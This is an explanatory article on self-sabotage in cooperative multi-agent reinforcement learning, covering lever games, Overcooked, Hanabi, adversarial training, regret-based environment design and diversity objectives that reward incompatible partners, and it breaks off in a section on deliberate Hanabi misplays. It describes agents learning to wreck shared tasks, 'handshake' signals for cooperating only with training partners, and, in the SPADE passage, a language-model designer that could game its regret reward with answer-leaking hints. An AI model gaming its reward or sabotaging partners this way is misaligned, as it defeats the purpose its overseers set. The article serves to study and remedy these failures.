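# Self-sabotage in cooperative multi-agent learning: why adversarial training breaks down among partners, and the proposed remedies

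## Cooperative games, partner populations and open-ended learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, programs that choose actions, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In its cooperative form, all the agents earn the same reward. Self-sabotage can arise when an agent's training objective rewards it for lowering a partner's score. The agent learns to wreck the common task, which lowers its own score too. Researchers encountered this failure when they borrowed a method from competitive games such as Go, where an agent gets stronger by training against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

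### A game with two levers

Two people sit in separate rooms and cannot talk. Each has a left lever and a right lever, and pulls one. If both pull left or both pull right, each receives 1 point; otherwise, neither receives anything.

| | Partner pulls left | Partner pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pulls left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent pulls right** | 0 | 1 |

Each cell contains only one number because both players always receive the same payoff. This makes it a common-payoff game, in which no player can gain by lowering another's payoff.

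A policy is an agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe. The lever game offers nothing to observe, so a policy there is a single number, the probability of pulling left. The return is the total reward that a team can expect over a whole game, usually with later rewards counted for less:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, rₜ is the shared reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The lever game lasts one step. If the agent pulls left with probability p and the partner with probability q, the return is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

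A best response is a policy that earns the highest possible return with a given partner. When q is above one half, the best response is to always pull left, and when q is below one half, it is to always pull right. When q is one half, every policy earns 0.5, so every policy is a best response. A policy can therefore be a best response even if its return is low, as long as no other policy would do better with that partner.

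In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself or with a partner that learns alongside it. Self-play on the lever game normally ends with both agents pulling left or both pulling right, depending on random details of the training run. Either way, the team's self-play score is 1. Each outcome is a convention, one of several equally workable ways for a team to coordinate.

Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs. For two-player teams A and B the usual cross-play score is the average over the two mixed teams:

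½ [J(π¹_A, π²_B) + J(π¹_B, π²_A)]

If team A has settled on left and team B on right, the score is 0, although each team is perfect by itself. If half of many independent runs settle on each side, the average score is 0.5.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with ten levers. Two players who pull the same lever earn 1, or 0.9 if it is the tenth. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Two strangers who each pick at random among those nine can expect about 0.11, but would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth. Other-play, the training method the paper proposes, finds the tenth lever by shuffling the labels of interchangeable actions separately for each agent during training. A rule such as "always pull the third one" then stops working, and only the 0.9 lever remains recognisable.

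Shuffling the labels helps players coordinate only when one option stands out from the rest. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five and no card differs from the rest in any way that matters. Shuffling the labels in this game removes conventions such as "always pick green" but gives the players no other way to coordinate. The paper's method shows each agent where its partner's attention lies, so the two can converge on a card during play.

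### Four larger games

Most of the experiments on self-sabotage use four games that pose the same problem at greater length.

Overcooked is a cooking game on a small grid. Two players carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, and both score for every delivery. Its standard kitchens differ in how much the players depend on each other. In Forced Coordination, one player must pass ingredients across a counter to the other, while in Asymmetric Advantages each has everything needed to work alone. A typical convention is to circle the kitchen clockwise, which causes a jam when the partner circles the other way. A later version hides the recipe from one player, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that self-play teams placed an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. With an unknown partner, the same agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish,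 and no method it tested solved the benchmark.

Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they must play cards of five colours in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three misplayed cards end the game. Players can tell each other about colours and ranks only through a limited supply of hints, so teams give hints extra meanings. Hu and colleagues describe a mismatch in which one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Some later experiments use smaller decks with three or four colours and ranks.

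In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect apples with a "load" action. Benintendi and colleagues used the variant in which agents can collect an apple only if both load it at the same time, so they must coordinate on which apple to approach.

STORM, short for Spatial-Temporal Representations of Matrix Games, resembles the lever game extended over space and time. Two agents with a limited field of view collect red and green coins, then meet to "interact". The game then draws one coin at random from each agent's collection and gives both agents a reward of 1 if the colours match. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also includes a variant in which the agents cannot see each other's position, and another with a corner square where both agents lose 0.1 for every step that either stands on it.

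### Partners from outside the training run

An agent is of limited use if it can cooperate only with the partner it trained with. Two related literatures study cooperation with new partners. Zero-shot coordination usually means that separately trained agents must cooperate without practising together, and that their designers all prepared them to do so. Ad hoc teamwork does not assume that the partner was prepared in this way. The agent may be paired with any competent partner and may adapt to it during play. This difference rarely matters for self-sabotage, so both terms below mean cooperation with a partner never met in training.

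The best-known measurement of the difficulty comes from Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners but 2.52 with each other. Part of that drop is probably due to the agents differing in network architecture as well as random seed. A published self-play agent scored 23.99 in self-play and still averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in seed. But scoring well with such similar partners is weak evidence that an agent will play well with unfamiliar ones. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged only 9.15 points with the same agent, compared with 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play.

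The caution applies to newer results too. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports almost perfect cross-play between seeds in full Hanabi, using a standard algorithm with an unusually large bonus for acting randomly during training. This removes much of the 2020 gap between runs of a single recipe, but agents trained with different recipes may still not work well together. Lauffer and colleagues trained two groups of self-play agents in the Forced Coordination kitchen with different sizes of that randomness bonus, and found the two groups completely incompatible. For this reason, some researchers now report cross-play between algorithms as a separate score.

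The usual answer to unfamiliar partners has two stages. The first builds a partner population, a set of policies that ought to cover the ways a stranger might play. The second trains one further agent, the ego agent, with partners drawn from that set. In the simplest version each partner is equally likely, and the ego agent learns the policy with the highest average return:

maximise over π_ego: E[J(π_partner, π_ego)], with π_partner drawn uniformly from the population

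If the population in the lever game has one partner that always pulls left and one that always pulls right, no ego policy can average more than 0.5 points in a single round. Over five rounds, with each pull visible afterwards, the ego agent can guess in the first round and then copy its partner, which earns an average of 4.5 points out of 5. The gain comes entirely from memory. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lets the ego agent's actions depend on the history of play, while its teammates react only to the current state.

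Adapting gets harder as the number of conventions grows. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob has to guess the number. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and either player may bail out for 0. There are 24 ways to assign the four signals to the four numbers, and Bob has sixteen rounds to work out which one Alice uses. Bob agents trained with a small pool of Alices did well. With larger pools, a single Bob drifted towards one fixed, middling policy. Ni and colleagues explain this policy as an easy local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, though a very different policy would do better. Diversity in the population therefore makes the second stage harder. Their remedy is to sort the partners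 into clusters, train a specialist for each cluster, and pick a specialist during play by inferring the partner's intentions.

Researchers build the partner population in several ways. Fictitious co-play trains many pairs from different seeds and keeps copies from the start, middle and end of training, so that the ego agent trains with partners of varying skill. Other methods reward randomness in the population's average policy, or add random side-rewards so that partners behave differently. Adversarial diversity, the method most relevant to self-sabotage, trains the population to score high in self-play and low in cross-play.

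"Population-based training" is a common name for the second stage or for the whole procedure. In the literature on cooperation, including Ni and colleagues, the phrase means training an agent with a population of other agents, as it does here. Elsewhere in machine learning, it means a way of tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm such as its step size. Many copies of one learner, which need never play together, train in parallel, and from time to time the weak copies take over the weights and slightly altered settings of the strong ones.

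However a designer fills the population, it is finite and stays fixed after the first stage. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tried several ideas on Hanabi, including population training, and got poor cross-play from all of them. Wang and colleagues object that even a diverse population leaves out most possible strategies, and that the first stage is not tailored to what the ego agent has yet to learn. They propose to keep generating partners while the ego agent trains.

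### What makes learning open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as a design, a policy or a partner. The observer predicts artifacts from those already seen, and ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts.

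- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. To an observer who stops learning at t, something less predictable is always still to come.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

An example with two television sets shows why the criterion needs both conditions. One set displays uniform random noise, which is no longer new in the relevant sense once a viewer has learned its statistics. The other occasionally switches to a channel with an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch is novel, but no amount of earlier viewing helps the viewer predict the next channel.

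Hughes and colleagues consider the Go program AlphaGo open-ended. Human players improve their results against it by studying its moves, but further training keeps producing policies that beat them. Most systems are open-ended only for a while. Their other example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, which showed little new behaviour after about a month of training.

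Wang and colleagues apply the criterion to teamwork. The ego agent is the observer, the generated teammates are the artifacts, and the error is the ego agent's regret, meaning how far its return with a teammate falls short of the return of that teammate's best response. They argue for novelty on the grounds that the generator builds each new teammate to make this regret large. As evidence of learnability, they report that the ego agent's results with a fixed set of unseen teammates improved during training. The argument for learnability is stronger because it rests on measurements, whereas a generator that aims for ever harder teammates may not find them.

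Suppose the partner in the lever game has a third lever that jams the machine and takes a point from both players, whatever the other one pulls. Lauffer and colleagues analyse a small game with such an action. An ego agent that has met only left-pullers and right-pullers has seen nothing like a partner that always jams, and its return drops to −1. If novelty is measured by lost points, the jamming partner may well count as novel. In a kitchen game, where there are many ways to keep a soup from being served, a generator could produce such partners for a long time without repeating itself.

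None of them would meet the learnability criterion, which requires ℓ(t′, T) to be smaller than ℓ(t, T). The ego agent loses the same point after a thousand games as after one, so the two are equal. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it has brought more reward than the alternatives, but with a jammed machine left and right bring the same reward, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring either. Wang and colleagues add that time spent with such a partner yields little information about the behaviour that competent teammates reward.

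The verdict depends on the choice of error, which Hughes and colleagues leave to the observer. An observer who only wanted to predict the jammer's next move would find it very easy to learn. If the error is regret, the jammer is not even novel, because the best response to it also earns −1, so the regret is zero.

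## Why open-ended learning relies on adversaries

An agent learns little more from a fixed set of training partners once it can handle all of them. In competitive games, researchers avoid this problem by training the opponent as well.

A penalty shootout between two learning agents, a kicker and a goalkeeper, is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. At first the keeper stands still, and the kicker learns to shoot into the left corner. The keeper loses points for each goal, so its training makes a dive to the left more likely. Once the keeper saves shots to the left, the kicker's training shifts towards the right, where shots still succeed. Each player's improvement lowers the other's return, which gives the other a reason to change. Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum because the lessons come from the agents' own learning rather than from a designer.

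The opponent also stays at roughly the right level. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this matters with the Elo model, which chess federations use for ratings. If f(v) is the rating of agent v, the model gives its chance of beating agent w as

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

With α set to 1, an agent that gains one rating point against an equal opponent raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. The same gain against an opponent five points weaker raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%, too small a difference to learn much from. A far stronger opponent is also a problem, because learning can stall when an agent loses whatever it does (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025, *Foundation Model Self-Play*). Self-play avoids both problems because the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent.

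### Why self-play can go in circles

This only works if beating the latest opponent also means getting better in general. Balduzzi and colleagues write φ(v, w) for the result of agent v against agent w, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), and distinguish two pure cases:

- In a transitive game, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). Every agent has a rating, and the higher-rated agent wins.
- In a cyclic game, the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w is zero for every agent v. Wins against some opponents always come with losses against others.

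They prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Real games usually contain both, and *A-PSRO* (2023) describes the resulting shape as a spinning top, an image from earlier work.

Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Suppose self-play begins with an agent that always plays rock. The best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new agent always beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first, so training could continue forever without producing a better player.

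Keeping the old agents breaks the cycle if each new agent trains against a Nash equilibrium of the stored population, which is a mixture of strategies that no stored strategy can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, if only rock is stored, the new agent learns paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of those two is to always play paper, and the next agent learns scissors. Once all three are stored, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Every response to that mixture earns zero on average, so the search stops at a strategy that nobody can exploit.

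Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extend this procedure to games with too many strategies to list. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Simulate games between the stored policies and record the average results in a table.
2. Compute from the table how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent.
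3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those frequencies.
4. Add the new policy to the store and start again.

Several older methods differ only in the second step. Always using the newest stored policy can make the loop cycle, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. Using all stored policies equally often gives fictitious play, and using them at their equilibrium frequencies gives the double oracle algorithm from the example above.

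Balduzzi and colleagues compared some of these choices in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each distribute ten coins over three areas and whoever wins more areas wins. The final agent from plain self-play did worst, but the full collection of agents that self-play produced along the way slightly outperformed both the equal-frequency and the equilibrium versions of PSRO. Much of the benefit in this game therefore seems to come from simply keeping old agents.

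Their own variant, which trains each agent only against opponents it already beats or ties with, did best. The more obvious plan is to train each agent against the opponents that beat it, but in rock-paper-scissors this makes rock more like scissors, paper more like rock and scissors more like paper, so the population loses variety. Pressure on weaknesses can make a single agent harder to beat, but it does not by itself produce a varied population.

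The best-known system built on these ideas is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained in a league, a large population of agents with different objectives. Some of them, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the others. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) presents one recent variant of PSRO.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

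Self-play finds weaknesses only as a side effect of two agents competing. A more direct method is to freeze one agent, the victim, and train an opponent solely to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, call the result an adversarial policy. Its objective is the ordinary one for a competitive player, with the victim's policy held fixed:

maximise over π_adversary: E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where Rₜ is the adversary's reward at step t

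In the experiments, the adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, which then won 99% of games against the adversary. Hiding the position hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose success rate rose to 78%. The adversary had found body positions that confused the runner's neural network. The results also form a rock-paper-scissors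 cycle in a game where most people would expect the better athlete to win.

Adversarial training adds the second half of the loop by retraining the victim against the adversary. The ideal outcome is a victim whose return is as high as possible against its worst opponent:

maximise over π_victim: min over π_adversary of E[victim's return]

One round of retraining cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner up. A runner retrained only against the adversary also forgot how to deal with a normal blocker, and even when the runner practised against both, the normal blocker's success rate rose from 48% to 57%.

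Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that agents lose to adversaries because they have met too few kinds of opponent in training. They trained agents against populations of 20 to 80 opponents in Laser Tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a light beam. New adversaries could still beat these agents, but on average they needed more training to do so than against agents trained by self-play. Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times the computation, and in the second game they tried, using more than two opponents brought no significant benefit.

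### Making environments hard but solvable

An adversary can also control an agent's training environment. In a maze, for example, it could place the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares two objectives for such an adversary.

The simpler one is minimax return. If θ stands for the design of the environment and U(π, θ) for the return of policy π in it, the adversary solves

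minimise over θ: U(π, θ)

The easiest way for a maze designer to defeat the agent is to wall off the goal. The agent then gets no reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors can't force the agent to fail like this, because an agent that picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone.

Dennis and colleagues' alternative is an algorithm called PAIRED, which brings in a second learner. The agent that the researchers want to train is the protagonist, and the second learner is the antagonist. Both play in every environment that the adversary builds. The adversary's reward is the difference between their returns, an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

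regret(θ) = U(π_antagonist, θ) − U(π_protagonist, θ)

The adversary and the antagonist train to raise this number and the protagonist trains to lower it. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1 point, minus 0.01 for every step taken. Four mazes would then give the following rewards:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Adversary's reward under minimax return | Adversary's reward under regret |
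|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long maze, only the antagonist solves it | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Short maze, only the antagonist solves it | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Easy maze, both solve it | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |

Under minimax return, the adversary gets the same reward from the impossible maze as from the two solvable mazes that the protagonist has not solved yet. The protagonist may solve those two later, so only the impossible maze is sure to keep rewarding the adversary. Under regret, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails in it too. To get a reward, it has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve.

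The regret column also shows why the difficulty rises gradually. The short unsolved maze gives the adversary a higher reward than the long one because the antagonist finishes it in fewer steps. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. When the protagonist learns that maze, the reward disappears and the adversary has to move on to a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if its policy and the adversary's team are at equilibrium, with the team playing its joint best response. Training may never reach that point. The antagonist is also still learning, so a solvable maze that it cannot yet solve looks the same as an impossible one.

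The experiments support the main argument. The researchers tested trained agents on hand-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained under minimax return and none for agents trained on random mazes. In another, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. These success rates are low, but PAIRED clearly did best in both mazes. A version of minimax training that used populations of agents and adversaries was little better than random mazes at teaching agents to solve longer mazes. Using a population helps against cycling, but the objective still rewards adversaries for creating impossible tasks.

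A simulated hopping robot showed the same problem more directly. An adversary could apply forces to the robot's joints, and the researchers slowly raised the adversary's strength. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training.

### Curricula driven by foundation models

The adversary in PAIRED could move walls but could not invent a new kind of task. Recent work replaces it with a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can write programs.

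In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have one language model play two roles. As a designer, it writes a small game or a tool-use task as a Python program, together with a hint. As a solver, it attempts the task both with the hint and without it. The designer's reward includes the gap between the two results:

regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

The solver with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. If it fails even with help, the gap is zero and the impossible task earns no regret reward. The designer could still exploit this version with a task that depends on a secret found only in the hint, which would show high regret but teach very little. The designer's instructions therefore forbid hints that reveal the exact answer. Regret also carries only 40% of the weight in the designer's reward, and the other 60% favours tasks that the solver solves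 about half the time without help.

The largest model that Liu and colleagues trained this way averaged 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, compared with 53.0 for the same model trained on the best fixed set of environments and 50.2 before either kind of training. The comparison is good evidence for a curriculum that adapts to the learner but weaker evidence for regret in particular, since the designer also received outside documents and a memory of its earlier tasks. Without the outside documents, the diversity of the generated environments fell from 0.68 to 0.04 on the paper's measure.

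Dharna and colleagues use foundation models to write the competing programs. In Car Tag, a chase between a pursuer and an evader, the model is given the code of both players and the result of their match, then rewrites one player to do better. It can jump from one kind of strategy to another, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy in small steps. The simplest version keeps one program per side. A second keeps an archive of programs that differ from each other, regardless of how well they play. The third, which they consider the most promising, adds a new program to the archive if it is novel and otherwise has it compete with its nearest neighbour for a place. The first and third versions beat strong strategies written by people. An archive is needed as well as a competitor because, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns only to beat its current opponent can cycle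 through the same strategies.

Some current work trains cooperative teams without an adversary. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, give a video-language model recordings of a StarCraft team and ask it to choose the next training task. One team had won no games, but the video showed it gaining a clear advantage before losing to a single remaining enemy. The model kept the team on the same task, and its win rate rose to about 80%. The method produced better curricula than methods that rank tasks by a numerical score. However, it varies the battles, and it remains unclear whether the agents could cooperate with teammates from another training run.

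### What cooperative self-play lacks

In a common-payoff game, self-play still gives each agent a partner that learns. But the partner shares the agent's reward, so it gains by avoiding the agent's weaknesses, whereas an opponent would gain by exposing them.

The lever game shows this difference. If p and q are again the two players' probabilities of pulling left, raising p changes the return at a rate of 2q − 1. When both start at 0.6, the rate is 0.2, so both learn to pull left more often, which increases the incentive to pull left until both do it every time. The first player now scores 0 with anyone who pulls right, but it almost never meets that situation in training because its partner's probability of pulling right, 1 − q, has shrunk towards zero. The partner could expose the problem by pulling right, but would lose a point.

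The clockwise habit in Overcooked can arise in the same way. If one cook blocks the way whenever the other walks anticlockwise, the other stops walking that way, and the first never learns to step aside.

Storing old partners does not help here as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If the PSRO loop in the lever game starts with a policy that always pulls left, the best response is also to pull left, so the loop keeps adding left-pullers. Lanctot and colleagues note that fictitious play is known to converge in games with identical payoffs. Convergence is good for a team that only needs to play with itself, but it ends the curriculum as soon as the team has a convention that works.

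Lanctot and colleagues also measured cross-play by pairing agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed. In their version of Laser Tag, where a hit earns a point but takes nothing from the other player, mixed pairs earned between 34% and 72% less in total than pairs that had trained together. Training against a range of stored policies reduced this gap to between 5.5% and 15%. In a game where two agents share a reward when both reach their destinations, mixed pairs earned only about 2% less, presumably because each agent can get there independently. A shared reward therefore makes agents incompatible only if the task also requires them to coordinate.

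People who play with such agents run into the same problem. In 2019, Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced the Overcooked benchmark in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained an agent to partner with this model and compared it with agents trained by self-play and population-based training. The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the imitation model they did significantly worse than the agent trained for such a partner. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

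Carroll and colleagues point out that in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent is safe with an imperfect one, whose mistakes can only help it. In a cooperative game, they add, an agent that prepares for a perfect partner may depend on that partner doing exactly the right thing. A human partner who makes a different choice, even a sensible one, can leave both players with nothing.

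Training with a model of human play is one remedy, but it requires recordings of people for every new task, and the model covers only the habits of the people recorded. An adversary, which is rewarded for lowering the ego agent's score, is meant to find the missing partners automatically. If the ego agent always pulls left, the adversary will learn to pull right. Over several rounds, the ego agent can learn to copy its partner's first pull, which also prepares it for strangers. The adversary would then have to find a new way to make it fail, and training would continue. Wang and colleagues' teammate generator is based on this reasoning and uses regret to measure failure.

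Gleave and colleagues deliberately limited their attacks to zero-sum games. They point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving, because a driver has to rely on other drivers to some extent. An adversary on the same road can lower everyone's return simply by refusing to cooperate.

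## How an adversarial objective turns cooperating agents against their own goal

An adversary that refuses to cooperate in a shared task has learned what its objective rewards. In a zero-sum game, an adversary raises its own return by lowering the victim's. In a common-payoff game, both agents receive the same return, so training the adversary to lower the victim's return also trains it to lower its own.

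Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage as a policy acting against the agent's own incentive in the underlying game because the optimisation problem adds objectives that differ from that game's incentives.

Researchers have trained cooperative agents to lower a partner's return, lower the cross-play scores within a population, or raise a partner's regret. Games with only a few actions are enough to show how each objective can lead to self-sabotage.

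### Minimising a partner's return

In Lauffer and colleagues' simplest example, the victim picks a row of a table and the adversary picks a column. Both receive the number in the chosen cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Columns C and D make up a lever game, and E is a lever that jams the machine. If the victim plays A with probability p, and the adversary plays C, D and E with probabilities c, d and e, the return is

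U = pc + (1 − p)d − e

Against this victim, C yields p, D yields 1 − p and E yields −1. Probabilities are never negative, so E gives the lowest return whatever the victim does, and the adversary learns to play it every time.

Meanwhile, the victim changes p to try to raise U. The return changes with p at a rate of c − d. If the adversary starts with c = 0.5, d = 0.3 and e = 0.2, the rate is 0.2 and the victim learns to play A more often. As e approaches 1, c and d approach 0, and so does the rate. The victim's policy therefore stops changing once the adversary almost always plays E. A victim that always played A before that point still does, and it still scores 0 with a partner that plays D.

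Without column E, the adversary would push the victim towards playing each row half the time, which earns 0.5 with either remaining column. Adding that single action removes this useful pressure.

The extra action doesn't have to be harmful. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' games, C gives 0.9 with A and 0 with B, D gives 0 with A and 0.9 with B, and E gives 1 with either row. Any partner trying to maximise the score would play E, and the victim's choice would not matter. An adversary that minimises the return avoids E. In their runs it oscillated between C and D, always moving to the column the victim was not prepared for. The victim does keep learning in this game, but it learns to cope with partners who refuse the best action. By playing each row half the time, it can guarantee an average of 0.45, when it could score 1 without any preparation if its partner played E.

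In larger games, an adversary can produce the effect of the jammed lever in many ways. In STORM, for instance, it can keep both players' rewards at zero by never picking up a coin.

### Rewarding teams for being incompatible

People build partner populations to get partners with different conventions, not to cause failure for its own sake, but it is hard to measure how different two conventions are. Comparing the actions of two policies is a poor guide. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a walking robot that could satisfy such a measure by wiggling a finger at some point during each walk, without finding a new gait.

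Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies (LIPO)*, proposed judging policies by whether they can work together. If two teams each do well but their members fail when mixed, the teams have presumably found different solutions. They argue that methods that vary only the agents' actions use no information about the task's goal, and so may produce only variations on one solution. Rahman and colleagues built another method, BRDiv, on the same principle. Cui and colleagues studied the case where one new policy must differ from a single existing one.

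For m teams, the adversarial diversity objective can take this form:

maximise over π₁, …, π_m: Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (λ / (m − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} J(πᵢ, πⱼ) ]

J(πᵢ, πᵢ) is the self-play score of team i. J(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the cross-play score, the return of a mixed team whose first player comes from team i and whose second comes from team j. The weight λ sets how much a low cross-play score counts relative to a high self-play score.

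In the two-lever game, the formula works as its designers intended. Two teams that both pull left get 1 + 1 − λ(1 + 1), or 2 − 2λ. A team that pulls left and a team that pulls right get 2, because both mixed teams score 0. Any positive λ therefore favours a population that contains both conventions.

Now consider another game from Lauffer and colleagues, where one column is slightly worse than its neighbour:

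| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

D is a dominated action. It pays 0.9 instead of 1 when the partner plays A, and −1 instead of 0 when the partner plays B, so a player who could choose C has no reason to choose D. The two good conventions are A with C and B with E. But the objective assigns a higher value to a population that uses D:

| Two teams | Self-play scores | Cross-play scores | Value of the objective |
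|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C) and (B, E) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| (A, D) and (B, E) | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 1.9 + λ |

Swapping C for D lowers the first team's self-play score by 0.1. It also lowers one cross-play score, that of the mixed team of B and D, by 1 point. The swap raises the objective whenever λ is above 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the weight that Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, the sabotaging population scores 2.15 and the honest one scores 2.

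More generally, in a two-team population, an action that lowers a team's self-play score by x points and its cross-play total by y points improves the team's objective when λ > x / y. In a population of m teams, λ is divided equally among the other m − 1 teams. If an action lowers the self-play score by 0.1 and the cross-play score with just one other team by 1, it improves the objective only when λ > 0.1(m − 1). If it lowers the cross-play score with every other team by 1, the threshold is still 0.1.

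A weight small enough to prevent sabotage can also exclude legitimate conventions, because some of them score lower in self-play. Suppose a team scores 1 when both agents choose left and 0.7 when both choose right. A second team that moves from left to right loses 0.3 in self-play and lowers both cross-play scores from 1 to 0, so λ must be above 0.15 before the population includes the right-hand convention. With a weight that high, playing D in the game above also improves the objective. The objective counts points lost in self-play and points removed from cross-play, but not whether a new way of playing caused those changes.

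### Handshakes

In a game with a single move, an agent can't tell who its partner is, so if it picks D to sabotage others, it also sabotages its own teammate. In a game with several moves, it can identify its partner before deciding whether to sabotage.

In a five-round version of the lever game with the jamming lever, players can see every pull after it is made. One team follows the rule "pull left, but if your partner ever pulls right, jam the machine for the rest of the game". A second team follows the same rule with left and right swapped. Nobody jams when playing within their own team, so both self-play scores are 5. When players from the two teams meet, they score 0 in the first round and lose a point in each of the remaining four. The objective is therefore 5 + 5 − λ(−4 − 4), or 10 + 8λ. If each player had kept to their own lever, both cross-play scores would have been 0 and the objective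 would have been 10. Because sabotage now leaves the self-play scores unchanged, it raises the objective at any weight λ above zero.

The first pull in this example acts as a handshake, a signal by which agents recognise their training partner and cooperate only with it. Here the handshake is also part of the team's convention, but it does not have to be. Two teams of cooks could share the same routine for making soup and differ only in whether they step up or down at the start of the game. If each cook then blocks the kitchen whenever the other takes the wrong step, the cross-play score falls to zero. Judged by that score, the teams have incompatible ways of playing, even though they cook in the same way.

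In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) consider handshakes a critical problem for any method that minimises cross-play, and point out that Charakorn and colleagues' method does nothing to prevent them. They add that the results of that method agree with those of their own method when the weight of its corrective term is set to zero.

An ego agent that trains with such a population has to learn the signals its various partners require before they cooperate. These signals are of little use with a stranger, who won't know any of them.

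### Deliberate misplays in Hanabi

Sabotage in Hanabi is easy to carry out and unusually easy to detect. A team that misplays three cards scores 0 no matter how many cards it has already stacked, so a player can ruin any game with three bad moves. The hints a player has received also show which of its cards can't be playable. An observer can therefore count how often an agent plays a card it had enough information to reject.

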